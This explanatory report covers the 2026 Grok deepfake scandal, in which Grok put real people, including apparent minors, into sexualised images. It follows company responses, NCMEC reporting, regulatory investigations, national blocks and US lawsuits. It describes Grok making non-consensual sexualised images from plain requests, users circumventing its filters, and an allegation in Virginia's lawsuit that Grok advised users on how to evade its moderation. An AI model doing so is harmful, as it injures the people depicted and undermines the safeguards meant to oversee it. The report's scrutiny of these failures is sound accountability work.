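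In an updated privacy assessment, X wrote that the December incident "evidences the effectiveness of this incident response protocol". The Commissioner noted that the companies had started the protocol on 28 December and then taken more than ten days to introduce technical measures.

xAI later described further work, including better detection of minors and of requests to remove or alter clothing. It was also testing a system that would take a prompt's context into account. The Commissioner welcomed these steps, but found in June that the companies had not shown that their safeguards worked. The companies refused his recommendation to suspend Grok Imagine until they could show this, but promised quarterly reports with statistics, which should eventually provide the missing evidence.

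### From "Legacy Media Lies" to "zero tolerance"

At first the companies said almost nothing. The @Grok account posted an apology for an image of two young girls, but a user had prompted the chatbot to write it, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) explains, and xAI itself had still not acknowledged the problem. Journalists who wrote to the company got the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies".

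Musk, who had already joined in with the bikini pictures, responded to the trend on 2 January with a laughing emoji. But the next day he warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". xAI continued to hold users responsible, and in July it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*).

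On 14 January, Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". This denial is narrow, and CCDH's estimate for children could be right even if Musk's statement was true, because the estimate was not limited to nudity. Musk added that Grok refused to make anything illegal, and that if "adversarial hacking" of prompts produced something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately". Reuters' reporters obtained sexualised images from Grok without such hacking.

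Later the same day, X's safety team declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity and announced the new block. But xAI still replied "Legacy Media Lies" when Reuters asked about its test results.

SpaceX was more candid with investors, warning in a May filing that Grok's more permissive modes carried "heightened risks", including potentially non-consensual imagery. By November, when two US states sued, X was responding in a much more serious tone, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026).

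### Reports of child abuse material

American law requires online services to report suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police. xAI sent it more than 135,000 reports in 2025. NCMEC originally judged over 90 per cent of them unusable because they contained too little information about the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026).

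NCMEC and xAI give different accounts of how xAI's reports were improved. NCMEC says it met xAI's staff at the company's headquarters and eventually had to take the matter to X, after which xAI resubmitted all its past reports with more detail. Fernández (2026), who handles government affairs for xAI in the Americas, told the committee's chairman in a letter that xAI had "promptly arranged a live meeting" after getting feedback in late 2025. He did not mention X's intervention. He wrote that xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users by 10 January, and that every report in 2026 contained the additional information, such as names, email addresses and phone numbers where xAI had them. NCMEC agrees that the reports have improved but says they could still be better.

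xAI had already filed another 127,000 reports by 22 April 2026, about three times the previous year's daily rate. This could mean more abuse, better detection or both. It is not a count of images that Grok made. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, explains that when a company ticks the AI box on NCMEC's form, the report may concern a newly generated image, but it may equally concern a text request or someone's attempt to upload a known abuse image.

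## What have regulators, lawmakers and courts done?

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found in June 2026 that X and xAI had broken Canadian privacy law, but he has no power to fine them. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and the European Commission can impose fines, but neither seems to have decided its case by early December. In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued in late November, after Baltimore and more than a dozen individuals had already done so. Several countries also changed their laws during 2026, but most of the changes came too late to cover the New Year images.

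### Did X meet its duties as a platform?

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires social networks to assess the risk of illegal content spreading on them, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. The Act treats intimate image abuse and CSAM as priorities. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It is investigating how X handled the risk and spread of the images, not whether xAI should have built a tool that could make them.

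Most of the Act does not apply to standalone Grok. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the law covers services on which users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. When someone makes a picture in a private chat with a bot that isn't searching the web, no other user encounters it there, so the duties on illegal content don't apply. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the app, even though the app was producing more explicit material than X. It could only consider whether xAI had broken the rule that pornographic services must check users' ages. The Act applies more easily to the @Grok account's pictures, because they appear in public threads on X.

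The case originally also covered children's access to pornography on X. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), explains why the regulator dropped that part in October. Ofcom had found that accounts with no proof of age could, in certain circumstances, open age-restricted pornography. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it immediately when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom made no finding on the duties it dropped and may return to them. The part about intimate images and CSAM is still open.

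If Ofcom concludes that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional decision and let X respond before making a final one. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, Ofcom can also ask a court to order advertisers or payment companies to withdraw, or internet providers to block the site. A block looks unlikely. Ofcom has said that it would not seek one routinely because of the effect on free expression, and the flood of images from @Grok had subsided by the end of January.

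The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, points out that X has published three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. She argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. In one of the reports, X also classed the spread of CSAM on its platform as a "low risk item".

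Vergnolle's argument seems strongest for the @Grok account, whose pictures appeared on X, and for the private chat window, which X provides. It is weaker for the standalone app, which xAI runs, although X's "Edit image" button sent people to the Grok website. The Commission had not decided the case when she wrote on 3 December. She calls it a test of the law because there is little doubt that CSAM is illegal. But images that appeared to show children made up less than 1 per cent of CCDH's estimate, and it is much less clear whether a bikini edit of an adult is illegal.

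### Did the companies misuse personal data?

The Canadian investigation dealt with two questions under the federal private-sector privacy law: whether the companies had consent, and whether their purpose was appropriate.

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada decided that a fake picture contains personal information if the person in it is identifiable, even when what it shows is false. He found that X and xAI needed express consent because sexualised images are sensitive, people who post holiday photographs don't expect strangers to use them to make fake nudes, and the fakes can do serious harm. The companies acknowledged that they had no process for getting consent, but argued that the user who types the prompt is the one collecting and using the information, and does so for "personal" and "artistic" purposes. The Commissioner disagreed, because the companies collect the photographs and prompts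 themselves and process them with a tool that they built and host as part of their business.

Canadian law also limits companies to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The Commissioner accepted that X and xAI had a legitimate interest in offering an image editor, but not one that allowed sexualised fakes of people who hadn't agreed. He found that they could have added strong safeguards before launch at a comparable cost. His report gives no costings, but the rival chatbots that refused Reuters' test prompts show that a useful general-purpose tool can have stricter limits. He conceded that checking the consent of everyone in a picture might be impractical on X, but did not accept this as an excuse because the companies had created the difficulty themselves.

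X and xAI disagreed with his conclusions and refused to suspend Grok Imagine. They accepted his other recommendations, including:

- an annual audit of Grok's safeguards by an independent third party
- a formal process for anticipating privacy problems in new products
- evidence that they regularly look for sexualised deepfakes that have got past the safeguards
- a progress report on user warnings and testing before release

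The formal process and the evidence of monitoring were due within six months, by around 11 December. The Commissioner classed the complaint as well founded and unresolved. He cannot order companies to comply or fine them, so X and xAI could refuse the suspension without facing a penalty from him. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) repeats his request for both powers.

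Britain's Information Commissioner's Office opened an investigation on 3 February into whether X and xAI had used personal data lawfully and built adequate safeguards into Grok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission began an inquiry under EU data protection law later that month. Neither seems to have announced a result by early December.

A British court may have to decide whether a fake image can invade someone's privacy. Jess Asato, a Labour MP, sued in June for misuse of private information after Grok users made sexualised images of her. The company argues that obviously fictitious AI-generated content cannot breach anyone's right to privacy, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026). The Canadian Commissioner took the opposite view, but under a different law that does not bind a British judge.

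### Temporary blocks and a criminal investigation

Three South-East Asian governments acted much faster than the regulators. Indonesia announced a block on Grok on 10 January, Malaysia followed a day later, and the Philippines blocked it on 16 January, citing its laws on child pornography and cybercrime. The Philippines restored access after five days, when xAI committed to removing certain tools. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X said it had added safety measures, and Indonesia followed on 1 February.

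X announced its worldwide restriction on @Grok and its geoblock four days after Indonesia acted. The national blocks may have made the company act sooner, but Ofcom had opened its case two days before the announcement, and California's attorney general began an investigation on the day of the announcement. It is doubtful that the promised measures were working reliably when access returned. Reuters' reporters were still getting sexualised images from Grok on 27 and 28 January, though they were in Britain and the United States, and the geoblock may have stopped more of these images in Asia.

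French ministers reported Grok's output to prosecutors on 2 January, calling it "manifestly illegal". Paris prosecutors were already investigating X over alleged manipulation of its algorithms and fraudulent extraction of data, and they widened the case to include sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial. On 3 February, investigators searched X's Paris offices with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. The prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to a hearing on 20 April. Musk did not attend, and the prosecutors said absences would not stop the investigation. Le Monde had reported in March that they suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. It is unclear how close the case was to charges by December.

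### What do the American plaintiffs argue?

| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | Central argument |
|---|---|---|
| Ashley St. Clair | 15 January, New York state court | xAI designed an unsafe product |
| Class action | 23 January, federal court in California | xAI knew the danger to women and girls and profited from it |
| Three Tennessee teenagers | 16 March, California | xAI is liable for CSAM that a user made from their photographs |
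| Baltimore | 24 March, city circuit court | xAI deceived consumers by promoting Grok as safe |
| Virginia | 23 November, state court in Richmond | The companies misrepresented their safeguards |
| Oregon | 23 November, state court in Multnomah County | The companies misrepresented safety, hid known risks and acted unconscionably |

Section 230, a 1996 American law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Lawyers dispute whether it covers pictures that a company's own AI makes. Plaintiffs therefore have a reason to focus on how the company designed Grok or described it to the public.

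The private suits mostly concern Grok's design. St. Clair alleges that Grok is a defective product. The plaintiffs in the January class action allege that xAI chose "to capitalize on the internet's seemingly insatiable appetite" for humiliating images (Bloomberg Government, *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*). The Tennessee teenagers allege that xAI's tool created abuse material, a more serious accusation than hosting it. Dupré writes that abusers allegedly used yearbook and homecoming photographs of one teenager, then spread the results online. The teenagers want damages and an immediate order to stop Grok producing such images.

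The three governments rely on consumer protection law, so they don't have to establish who legally made each picture if they can show that the companies misled the public about safety. City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) asks for civil penalties and an injunction against X, two xAI companies and SpaceX. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the city objects to xAI promoting Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people.

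Virginia and Oregon were the first states to sue, although attorneys general had been pressing xAI since January. In a joint letter that month, 35 of them asked how it would stop Grok making non-consensual sexual images, remove existing ones and take action against the users responsible. They also wanted X users to control whether others could edit their content, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company had told investors in October that Virginia was considering legal action.

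According to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), an Associated Press report, Virginia alleges that xAI's published system prompt, the standing instructions that guide Grok, included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. The state also alleges that the January paywall did not stop the images but "simply made that generation profitable". Claims Journal reports that, according to the lawsuit, state investigators found that Grok's moderation was inconsistent and that Grok advised users on how to get round it.

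Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate pre-release testing, effective filters and independent evaluation. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that the state also cites a rise in X's and xAI's combined reports of suspected child exploitation, from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. The rise is weak evidence about Grok because the figures include all of X's reports.

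Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation, and Oregon for penalties that it will specify at trial. Both states also want the companies to give up profits from the alleged conduct, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). Both cases had barely begun by early December.

### Are the users or the designers responsible?

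The company, whose AI division had taken the name SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, responded to the state suits with a statement calling sexual content involving minors "abhorrent". It blamed the users who had tried to make such material, saying they had knowingly broken its terms of service and worked hard to get round its safeguards. It also said it had promptly tightened its protections and now used classifiers to screen every prompt and finished image, and it called on the authorities to prosecute offenders.

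Some users did circumvent Grok's safeguards, as the company describes. But many typed plain requests for a bikini, and Reuters' reporters got sexualised pictures after telling Grok that the person had not consented. A plain request that works does not circumvent a safeguard. It may not have broken the rules either, since xAI's policy did not clearly cover swimwear edits of adults. The company's November promise that Grok's protections are designed to refuse "explicit images" of real people has a similar gap, because it could be true of a system that still puts a stranger in a bikini.

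The plaintiffs' claim that xAI deliberately made its safeguards weak is only partly supported. Virginia alleges that Musk led a strategy of using sexual content to set Grok apart from its rivals, and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". xAI built and advertised a mode that could produce nudity. It recognised in its own privacy assessment that people could use Grok for sexual exploitation, and press reports from May 2025 onwards showed users undressing real women in images. But Grok also had filters that blocked many requests for nudity, and both companies told the Canadian Commissioner that they never intended Grok to make sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. The public evidence makes a good case that the harm was foreseeable and the safeguards inadequate, but proving that xAI wanted pictures of people who hadn't consented would probably require internal documents.

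According to Claims Journal, the states allege that spicy mode turns existing photographs of people into nude images or videos. But when the Consumer Federation of America tested the mode in August 2025, it worked only on pictures that Grok had generated. The undressing on X came mainly from the separate editing tools.

Virginia's claim that the companies' assurances in January were misleading has better support. The company could reply that the standalone app's failures did not contradict its announcement of a worldwide block, which mentioned only the @Grok account. But xAI told the Canadian Commissioner that the same measures had covered the app since 14 January, and CBS News could still use the app to undress people in images on 26 January.

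xAI has meanwhile taken the argument about users to court. It sued one user in July, as Moon reported, and by late November SpaceX was suing at least two people whom it accused of misusing Grok to create CSAM. These suits may deter others, but they also depend on Grok having made the images, so they do little to show that its safeguards worked. Nor does a user's guilt clear the company. Irish police had 244 investigations connected with Grok by early March, about half involving suspected CSAM, while Irish regulators were separately examining the companies' conduct.

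### What would the new laws reach?

A ban on AI undressing tools under the EU's AI Act took effect in the first week of December 2026, too late to cover the New Year images. Because the ban applies to AI tools rather than social networks, it could in principle cover standalone Grok as well as the Grok account on X. It is hard to say whether a general-purpose image editor counts as an undressing tool if its owner prohibits undressing but its filters fail to prevent it. Vergnolle doubts that adding rules is better than vigorously enforcing those the EU already had.

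Sharing an intimate image without consent, including an AI-generated one, was already illegal in Britain. Since 6 February 2026 it has also been an offence to create such an image or ask for one. This closes part of the gap that Ofcom described, because it applies to someone who makes a fake in the standalone app and never posts it. The offence does not cover images created before that date, and it is better suited to prosecuting users than to changing how xAI designs Grok. The government also announced plans to ban nudification apps. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images. Those measures apply to platforms such as X, so they would not stop someone making an image in private.

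Whether these laws cover a picture of someone in a bikini depends on how each defines an intimate image. In spring 2026, Canadian MPs amended a criminal justice bill to cover "nearly nude" deepfakes. They voted down a broader proposal that would have included sexualised or humiliating pictures, such as those showing someone in a transparent bathing suit or covered in blood.

The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Act would cover a fake nude posted on X, but not most of the swimwear pictures, because its definition requires nudity or sexual conduct. It does not prohibit making an image that nobody publishes. The removal duty also depends on the victim finding the image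 and asking the platform to take it down. The sexualised images that WIRED found on Grok's website in June disappeared only when its journalists contacted the companies. Another bill, the Defiance Act, would let victims sue over such fakes; the Senate passed it unanimously in January 2026.
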